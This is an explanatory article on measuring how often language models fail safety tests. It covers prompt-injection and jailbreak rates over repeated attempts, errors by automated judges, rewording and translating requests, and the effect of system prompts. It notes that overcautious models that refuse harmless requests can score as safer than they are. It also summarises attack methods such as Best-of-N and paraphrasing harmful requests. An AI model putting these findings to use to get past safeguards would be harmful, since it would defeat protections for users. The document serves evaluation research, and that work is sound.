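Some developers now publish failure rates for more than one number of attempts. For its Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic had Gray Swan test the model against prompt injection, measuring the rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. The attacks came from a public competition and had already worked on several models. The card charts the results, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

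If every target in the test had been equally easy to attack, a one-attempt rate of 4.7% would have risen to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate was not far below 38% after ten attempts but was much lower than 99% after 100, so some targets must have been far harder to break than others.

These figures are for agents using tools in general. The same card reports a separate coding test, in which an adaptive tester had up to 200 attempts to refine its attack. With extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before acting, Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. The rates for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 17.7% and 70.0%. Sonnet therefore failed about 60 times as often as Opus at one attempt but only seven times as often at 200, so a claim that one model is some number of times safer than another is hard to interpret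 without the number of attempts.

Safeguards can also look better on one attempt than on many. When Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking, Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced its one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%. At 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. Those percentages match 12 and 13 out of 14 scenarios, so the increase could easily be chance. Still, the results show no sign that the safeguards stopped a persistent tester.

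The effect of more attempts also varies by task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, its failure rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% at 200.

By July 2026, when the Claude Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic had retired the test with 100 attempts because its models were doing too well for the results to distinguish them. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the card reports results for up to 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% is not comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed.

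The Opus 5 card makes one reasonable comparison between different numbers of attempts. A single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Opus 5 had the lower rate despite facing more attempts, so a comparison at equal numbers would favor it even more. In the comparison of attack methods, by contrast, the 392 responses favored the method that came out ahead.

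The card reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success for its other hijacking tests. When Opus 5 operated a computer with extended thinking and no safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had had a 0.54% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about nine scenarios.

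With only 14 scenarios, the Wilson interval for the rate at 200 attempts still runs from about 1% to 31%.

Opus 4.8's 2.09% failure rate in coding, which Digital Applied also quoted, is a share of attempts too. The failures occurred in 15 of 40 scenarios. Under the same conditions, Claude Mythos 5 failed on 0.41% of attempts, across 11 scenarios. Opus 4.8 therefore failed about five times as often per attempt, but in only four more scenarios, a difference that could be due to chance.

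### Stopping early

Many testers save money by stopping work on a request after the first success. This does not change the rate at *k* attempts, provided every request without a success gets all *k* attempts. If the tester also records which attempt succeeded first, the same data give the rate at any smaller number of attempts.

Stopping at the first success can badly distort the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose that 2 of 100 requests succeed on every attempt, the other 98 never succeed, and the tester allows up to 100 attempts per request. The 2 successful requests use one attempt each, while the other 98 use 9,800 in total. Dividing 2 successes by 9,802 attempts gives 0.02%, although the model fails on 2% of requests when each is tried once.

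Averaging the failure rates of individual requests can cause the opposite error. If every request has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, some will happen to fail on the first or second attempt and get a recorded rate of 100% or 50%, which raises the average to about 8%. Using the share of requests that failed on the first attempt avoids both problems.

Broadwater suggests stopping once the estimated failure rate settles, which took about 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. That is sensible for estimating the average rate, but it is too few attempts to predict what a very persistent attacker could do. A request that fails 0.5% of the time has a 78% chance of showing no failures in 50 attempts. It may also be better to test new requests than to keep repeating the same ones. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave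 the most precise estimate of α.

Stopping a test because the result looks good is worse than stopping because it is precise enough. Suppose a tester compares two equally safe models, checks for a significant difference after each of five equal batches of attempts, and stops as soon as one appears. At the usual 5% level, the tester finds a false difference about 14% of the time. Setting the number of attempts in advance avoids this, as do statistical methods designed for repeated checks.

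### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the number of attempts and successes for each request, along with the stopping rule. If a tester made *M* attempts at a request without stopping early and *s* of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *s*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*),

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *M*. With one success in 100 attempts, for example, the chance for ten attempts is 10%. Averaging over the requests gives the rate at every *k* up to *M*, so two laboratories that made 50 and 200 attempts could compare their models at 50. If only the combined rates are available, they cannot.

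This calculation works only if the order of the attempts does not matter. In a campaign, the tenth attempt may be much stronger than the first, so the report needs to state whether the attempts were independent. It should also give the rate at which the judge wrongly flags harmless responses, because these errors add up over repeated attempts.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early tests had sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature zero, so it had in effect made only one attempt. They now divide the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In their main tests, the typical value was at least 0.97. A low value can have a harmless cause, such as a filter that always returns the same refusal, but it is a reason to check before reporting a rate at 100 attempts.

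## Errors made by the judge

A judge can miss a real failure, and it can flag a harmless response as a failure. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let α be a model's true failure rate. A share α of its responses are then real failures, and the judge flags a share TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α are harmless, and the judge flags a share FPR of those. The measured failure rate will on average be

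TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for a test with one attempt per request and a judge that is equally reliable on every request.

Suppose that two models both truly fail 2% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the failures of each. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless responses, perhaps because that model discusses the topic at length while refusing, but only 1% of the second model's. The measured rates will average

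- 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% for the first model
- 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.8% for the second.

The first model appears to fail more than twice as often as the second, although the two are equally safe. Almost three-quarters of its recorded failures are harmless responses.

False positives matter so much because nearly all of a well-defended model's responses are harmless. Missing a tenth of the first model's failures lowers its measured failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, while flagging a twentieth of its harmless responses raises it by 4.9. Missed failures matter more for models that fail often, so a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% overstates true failure rates below one third and understates those above it.

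The formula is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so the measured rate will on average lie between them. If a judge has an FPR of 5%, the measured rate will be about 5% even for a model that never fails.

### Judges that find one model harder

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both truly fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the measured failure rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other. The table shows the error rates these figures imply.

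| | One model | The other |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 76% |
| FPR | 30% | 16% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 60% | 46% |

A judge's accuracy also depends on how many of the responses are harmful, so a judge that scores well in one study may be unreliable in another. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defense for models that process audio, checked its judge against human verdicts on 500 responses and found 90.8% agreement. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, a false positive rate of 13.7%. If a model truly failed 2% of the time, a judge with those error rates would report a failure rate of about 15%.

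The paper concludes that its measured rates are upper bounds and that, if anything, they understate how much the defense helps. The rates are upper bounds on average unless the true rate is above about 90%. The claim about the defense depends on the judge making the same errors with and without the defense. The false positives came from safe responses that mentioned a dangerous topic, and a defense could easily change how often a model writes such responses.

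Chouldechova and colleagues collect cases in which judges made different errors on different models. A rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for a failure, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study found that measured failure rates fell as the target's responses got longer, possibly because judges make different errors on long text. Errors also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters, which can make the target produce rambling text that judges tend to flag. One judge flagged responses that consisted only of an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered those responses out.

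*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that take several messages, compared two judges' verdicts with human verdicts on five target models. A GPT judge's agreement with people was especially low on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. The other judge, LlamaGuard, flagged many harmless answers. When two newer judges scored the same benchmark, the failure rates they gave DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B differed by about 30%.

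The obvious remedy is to publish the judge's error rates separately for each target model, which Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreaking studies rarely do. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, is an exception and breaks the error rates down by model and type of harm.

### Changing the judge in Garak

Erez and colleagues scored every response in their Garak tests twice, once with the scanner's own judge for that category of attack and once with a general model-based judge, Grok-4.1. Averaged over the three target models, the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

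Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used a third, GPT-5.2, as the reference. Across the 22 categories, Grok-4.1 matched the reference on 89% of responses and Garak's judges matched it on 72%. The difference was largest for the Misleading attacks, where Garak's judge matched the reference only 2% of the time. For requests to write malware, Garak's judge matched it on 21% of responses, compared with 95% for Grok-4.1. Garak's judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, however. A majority vote of three model-based judges did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

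These "accuracies" are rates of agreement with GPT-5.2, which is also a language model and can be wrong. The first author labeled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If GPT-5.2 is wrong about 7% of all the responses, Garak's judges could be right about 65% to 79% of them, and Grok-4.1 about 82% to 96%, depending on how often they make the same errors as GPT-5.2. These ranges don't overlap, so the model-based judge was probably more accurate overall. But 200 labels are only about eight per category, too few to confirm the result for any one category.

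Erez and colleagues state in their abstract that reported scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. This is a theoretical maximum, not an observed change, and they calculate it from the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. If two judges disagree on 33% of responses, their failure rates differ by 33 points only when every disagreement goes the same way, and are equal when the disagreements are evenly split.

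Better judging was cheap in this case. Using Grok-4.1 as the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost less than $15. Replacing only the few judges where a change would help most raised overall agreement to 82% for an extra 15 cents.

### Human labels on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels as the reference. It ran five attack methods against four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 labels for the responses. (The paper once gives the total as 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 labels add up to 6,642.) People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work.

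The study then tested four existing judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of which people had labelled harmful. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's own classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses that one Llama model gave to undisguised requests. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't help, because its scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones. On some requests, the judges agreed nearly unanimously but were mostly wrong.

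The main limitation is that people labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, since most responses to attacks are plain refusals that any judge would get right. But leaving out these easy cases makes judges look much worse than they would on a full test.

Given 10,000 responses, 500 of them real failures, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would flag 450 real failures and 475 harmless responses. It would classify about 95% of the 10,000 correctly, but only about 49% of the 925 it flagged. A second judge that tended to make the same mistakes would also score near chance on those 925, even if it was right about nearly all the others. The near-chance result therefore applies to responses that one judge has already flagged, not to everything a model writes.

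Harmless responses that the judge flags as harmful are a serious problem, because a measured failure rate consists entirely of flagged responses. In one paper, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. The paper reports this share as 78%. That cannot be right, because it also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises from 1 to 5, so the top three scores can cover at most 60% of the responses.

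False positives also build up over repeated attempts, and Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for false positives.

The correction multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that are real failures. For a single attempt, this removes the false positives and leaves TPR × α, the judge's true positive rate times the true failure rate. The result is too low because it omits the failures that the judge missed. The study could not estimate the number of missed failures because nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe.

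### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the two equally safe models, the estimator gives (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5) and (2.78 − 1)/(90 − 1), which both equal 2%.

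In practice the tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label some responses that the judge has also scored. This is called a calibration set. Its labels are a sample too, so the corrected rate has two sources of random error. If *n* is the number of responses that only the judge scored, and the calibration set contains *m*₁ real failures and *m*₀ harmless responses, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

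√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ ) / (TPR − FPR),

where *p* is the measured rate. Dividing by TPR − FPR makes every error larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small, as it is for a judge that barely separates harmful from harmless responses.

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for the model with a measured failure rate of 6.7% and a true rate of 2%. The calibration set contains 100 real failures in every case.

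| Responses scored by the judge | 100 harmless responses labeled | 1,000 harmless responses labeled |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 0.8 |

With 100 harmless responses in the calibration set, a corrected rate of 2% would have a standard error of 2.5 points even if the test set were unlimited, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Almost all of that error comes from estimating the FPR, so a tester who expects few failures should use most of the labels on harmless responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method of allocating labels that shortens it.

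Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. If people labeled 1,100 randomly chosen responses from this model and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 0.4 points. That is half the standard error in the bottom right of the table, which assumes the same number of human labels plus unlimited labels from the judge.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the failure rate that people found in the calibration set. It then adjusts it by comparing how often the judge flags responses in the calibration set and in the full test. If the judge flags a larger share of responses in the full test, the calibration set probably contained too few failures by chance, and the estimate goes up. A version called PPI++ sets the size of the adjustment to keep the variance low, so a poor judge has little influence on the estimate.

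PPI++ needs human labels on responses from the model under test. A tester can in principle calibrate a judge once for the Rogan-Gladen correction and reuse the result on every model, which takes far fewer human labels. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this assumes the judge has the same error rates on every model. Suppose a tester labels responses from both of the equally safe models, pools them, and gets an average FPR of 3%. The corrected rates are then 4.3% and −0.3%, which widens the false gap between the models from 3.9 points to 4.5.

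A calibration set can also differ from the rest of the test. Maple and colleagues report that their judges missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones when compared with human verdicts. But the benchmark's overall failure rates, 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for disguised ones, are both below that 37.9%, and the correction would turn the 11.08% into an impossible true failure rate of −59%. The most likely explanation is that the responses people labeled were harder to judge than most. The MLCommons team also left one of its 12 attacks out of the results because the judges could not score it properly.

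When human labels are scarce, ruling out implausible error rates for the judge can improve the estimated failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, the TPR and the FPR together, but restricts the TPR and FPR to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduces the variance but can introduce some bias, because the real rates may be outside those ranges. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that treated responses separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest human labels.

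### Testing whether a model is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, present a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. It assumes that the model is unsafe and looks for strong evidence that it isn't. The steps are:

1. Estimate the TPR and FPR from a small set of human labels.
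2. Convert the limit into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit.
3. Lower that figure to allow for chance in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels.
4. Pass the model only if its measured rate is below the lowered figure.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of harmless responses. It scores 10,000 responses from each model. A model exactly at the limit would have a measured rate of 9.25%, and a model with a true rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.7%. If the calibration set contains 100 real failures and 1,000 harmless responses, the cutoff at the usual 5% risk of error is 8.0%, so the second model passes. With only 100 harmless responses, the cutoff falls to 5.8% and the same model doesn't pass. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 8.8%. Having to estimate those rates makes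 the tester less able to recognize safe models, a loss that Feng, Shen and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap".

The paper also derives when this test is more powerful than using the human labels alone. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the test is better when the true rate and the limit are both around 25%. When both are around 2%, the judge helps only if its FPR is below about 1.4%. The judge therefore has to be far better when failure rates are low, which is when people most want to save on labeling.

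In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the test kept the risk of passing an unsafe model at about the intended 5%. Prediction-powered methods usually passed more of the safe models, but they don't show how good the judge is. Feng, Shen and colleagues warn that their test's bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare. They also say that testers should use separate human labels to choose among several judges, because choosing and calibrating on the same labels makes the chosen judge look better than it is.

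### More requests and more judges

Using more requests makes the false gap between the two equally safe models look more convincing. With measured failure rates of 6.7% and 2.8%, about 460 requests per model give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, and several thousand make one almost certain.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that also accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. The ordinary ones were 53% to 70% smaller in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. On a separate set of 4,676 comparisons between chatbots, ordinary 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78% of the time.

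The safety application used three judges and 141 responses from four models. Differences among the judges, including in how they reacted to particular responses and instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original would cut it by only another 5%.

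These wider intervals show how much the score might have differed with other judges. They can be too wide for comparing two models with one judge, because a judge that is equally strict with both shifts both scores by the same amount. The comparison is distorted when the judge is stricter with one model than with the other, which Messing's method doesn't yet measure.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, did measure it, using 350,000 scores that nine judges gave for the quality of chatbot answers. Leaving out repeated runs, the error variance of a model's score relative to other models has the form

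*a*/(number of items) + *b*/(number of judges) + *c*/(items × judges),

where *b* is the variance from judges favoring particular models. Adding items shrinks the first and last terms but leaves *b* untouched. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the scores can get no higher than *S*/(*S* + *b*), where *S* is the variance of the models' average scores. For MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges in the calculation. It was 0.80 with only the six current ones, right at the level that researchers conventionally want.

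The size of *b* could be quite different for pass-or-fail verdicts on harm, and it also depends on how the judge works. When Anand's judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first.

Several judges can share the scoring without extra judge calls. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges to responses in rotation, so that each judge scores an equal share and their average differences in strictness cancel out. In a comparison of five models on MT-Bench, with five judge calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials when one randomly chosen judge scored everything, and in 20% with rotation. The models also served as the judges, and Qwen ranked itself joint first although the full panel ranked it last.

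The panel's average is only a stand-in for the truth in this study. If all the judges mistake long refusals for compliance, rotating them doesn't correct the error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found shared mistakes of this kind, which only human labels can reveal.

### When a shared judge preserves a ranking

If a judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on two models, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the measured gap between their failure rates shrinks on average to (TPR − FPR) times the true gap, but the models stay in the same order. Real judges won't have exactly the same error rates on both models, so it is more useful to know how much the rates can differ before the order changes.

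Suppose the judge catches the same share of both models' failures but has a higher FPR on the safer one. The order is still right on average if

(TPR − FPR on the less safe model) × true gap > (difference in FPR) × (1 − true rate of the safer model).

A judge might detect 90% of two models' failures but wrongly flag 5% of the first model's safe responses and 1% of the second's. If the first model truly fails 2% of the time, it will look safer only if the second truly fails more than about 6.4% of the time. The second model could therefore fail three times as often as the first and still look safer. The same judge would correctly rank models that fail 2% and 30% of the time.

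Counting only large effects also reduces the influence of the judge's errors. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in some area of harm, so a judge that wrongly flags a few percent of responses is unlikely to make an attack look universal when it isn't.

A rough idea of the judge's error rates is enough to check whether judge error could reverse the order of two measured rates. The original models A and B have measured rates of 6% and 16%. If the judge's TPR could be anywhere from 80% to 95% and its FPR anywhere from 0% to 5%, with different values for each model, the correction formula puts A's true rate between 1.1% and 7.5% and B's between 12.2% and 20%, ignoring sampling error. The ranges don't overlap, so A is safer on these requests whatever the exact error rates are within these limits. If the FPR could be as high as 10%,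 B's range would start at 7.1%, below the top of A's range, and judge error alone could explain the order.

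## The choice and wording of test requests

A judge can apply its criteria perfectly and still record failures that harm nobody, because some test requests ask for nothing harmful.

### Harmless requests in harmful lists

The comparison of 17 attack methods used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 activities that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Even when the requests were sent undisguised and only once each, failure rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. They reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why. One adult-content request was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and a reasonable reading of the policies would allow a model to answer it.

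The "political activities" category had similar problems. The original study reported that attacks there succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly broke it, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many only ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details it would need. In the study's published examples, Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy and answered the other nine or asked for more information. A judge that counted everything except a refusal as a failure would give Llama 3 a 90% failure rate.

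Harmless requests in a test set make overcautious models look safer than they are. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless and the judge counts any answer as a failure. A discerning model answers all 30 and fails on 4 of the 70 harmful requests, so its measured failure rate is 34%. An overcautious model refuses all 30 but fails on 14 of the 70, so its measured rate is only 14%, even though it fails 3.5 times as often on the harmful requests.

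Some requests are instead too difficult for the model to reveal anything about its safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared one model's responses in six languages and left out requests for song lyrics. The model reproduced English lyrics when asked but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so including these requests would have made it look safer in Yoruba.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. They recommend using only requests that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a test doesn't penalize developers for answers they deliberately allow. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out contested harms that some buyers care about.

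Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the list of requests affects the failure rate. They took five public tests, all based on AI companies' policies, and paired each test's requests with every test's judge. Across 13 open models, the median standard deviation in the failure rate was 9.9 percentage points when only the list changed and 15.5 when only the judge changed. The judge mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, so it isn't certain that judges matter more in general.

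The judges agreed most on lists whose makers had chosen requests with specific answers, and least on HarmEval, whose makers had used an automated filter to select highly toxic language. The safest model stayed near one end of the ranking throughout, and two of the least safe stayed near the other, but one model with extra training in finance ranged over nine positions. The tests ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

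### Rewording the same request

A clearly harmful request can be worded in many ways, but most tests use only one. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench in five forms and sent the same text to five models at temperature zero. They produced most of the new wordings with translation software, because language models often refuse to reword harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a usable harmful response.

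| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 5.4 | 7.6 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 18.9 |
| English paraphrase | 7.0 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Chinese | 6.2 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| English mixed with Chinese | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Indirect question | 6.2 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| At least one of the five | 12.4 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 25.1 |

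GPT-4o had the lowest rate in every row, but the order of the other models changed. With the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about twice as often as GPT-4o mini, while in Chinese, GPT-4o mini failed 1.7 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between them moved by 13 points, or about four standard errors, which is too large to be luck even after correcting for all 100 ways of choosing two models and two single wordings from the table.

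Some of these changes may come from the test itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71% of the original requests but only 59% of the Chinese ones, so more refusals do not explain its lower failure rate in Chinese. The researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens (word fragments), which may have removed the harmful part of some answers. The judge rated only 82% of the indirect questions as keeping the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% for the other new wordings.

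No single wording was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 differences in failure rate between a new wording and the original were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. But different requests failed in different wordings. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got safe responses in the original wording but failed in at least one other. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on two of the models and found no new failures, so chance variation in the responses doesn't explain this for those two. Chance variation could matter more elsewhere, since *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 7.8% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance at temperature zero.

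The bottom row of the table estimates a different quantity from the other rows, similar to a failure rate at five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest rate in that row, but DeepSeek-V3 has the highest with the original wording. On average, a single wording exposed 53% of the failures exposed by the five wordings combined, and three wordings exposed 85%. Rewording also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of harmless requests that they had answered before.

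Choosing the worst wording for each request raises the rates much more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 100 requests, using both the original wording and the most harmful paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. The models stayed in the same order, but the gap between Llama and Qwen narrowed from 6 percentage points to 3.

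The answer format can matter too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment on nine open models trained on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, and about twice as often when the question asked for a structured data format. *SameFact* (2026) gave models the same safety facts but varied how they had to respond, for example by making a judgment or by choosing an action. Nearly a third of pairwise orderings differed between two of these formats, although the orderings compared combinations of model and safety factor, not whole models.

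### Requests in other languages

Most public lists are in English, and safety training does not carry over equally to other languages, so tests that use these lists miss problems that appear in other languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) translated the same requests into 11 languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. A second model refused unsafe requests at about the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

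In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 requests in English and between five and eight in each of five other languages. Because the requests were the same in every language, McNemar's test applies. The difference from English is significant for Swahili and Bengali, with eight unsafe responses each (p = 0.008), but not for Tagalog, with five (p = 0.06).

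Translation also affects some models more than others. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. On English requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.56. Across English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.53 and GPT-4o 0.57, so the order reversed.

Failure rates even depend on how the requests are translated. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that four open models failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translated requests as on the English originals. Adapting the requests to local culture raised the failure rate of Apertus-8B further in all eight languages that the study charts, but lowered the rates of three other leading models in most of them.

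### System prompts and other settings

A system prompt can change the failure rate without changing the requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or answering directly. They used signal detection theory to separate a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, *d′*, from its general reluctance to refuse, *c*. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones, then

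*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

System prompts mainly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing. It was lower with the refusing prompts for all 13 models. The effects on *d′* were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a *d′* of 2.46, the average under the answering prompts, this change in *c* would raise refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 3.7% to 6.3%. If every response except a refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate would fall from 25% to 18%, although the model would be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

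The effect can be larger in a particular test. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to combine scattered information to work out that a request was harmful. Adding a safety-focused system prompt raised GPT-oss-20b's share of safe responses from 68% to 97%. A tester who gave such a prompt to one model but not another could easily rank them wrongly.

Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on 100 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, changing only details of the setup. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended setup, and on 71% to 85% with other reasonable setups, which differed in how the software formatted the conversation or how precisely it stored the model's numbers. Leaving out the system message lowered the rate to 47%. With only 100 requests, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop to 47%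 is too large to be explained that way. In another experiment, mishandling one invisible whitespace character reduced the success rate from 91% to 63%, so a bug in the testing software can make a model look more robust.

Many newer models can also reason before answering, and users can turn this off to save money. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the versions behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would therefore have missed the difference between them.

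### The mix of harms

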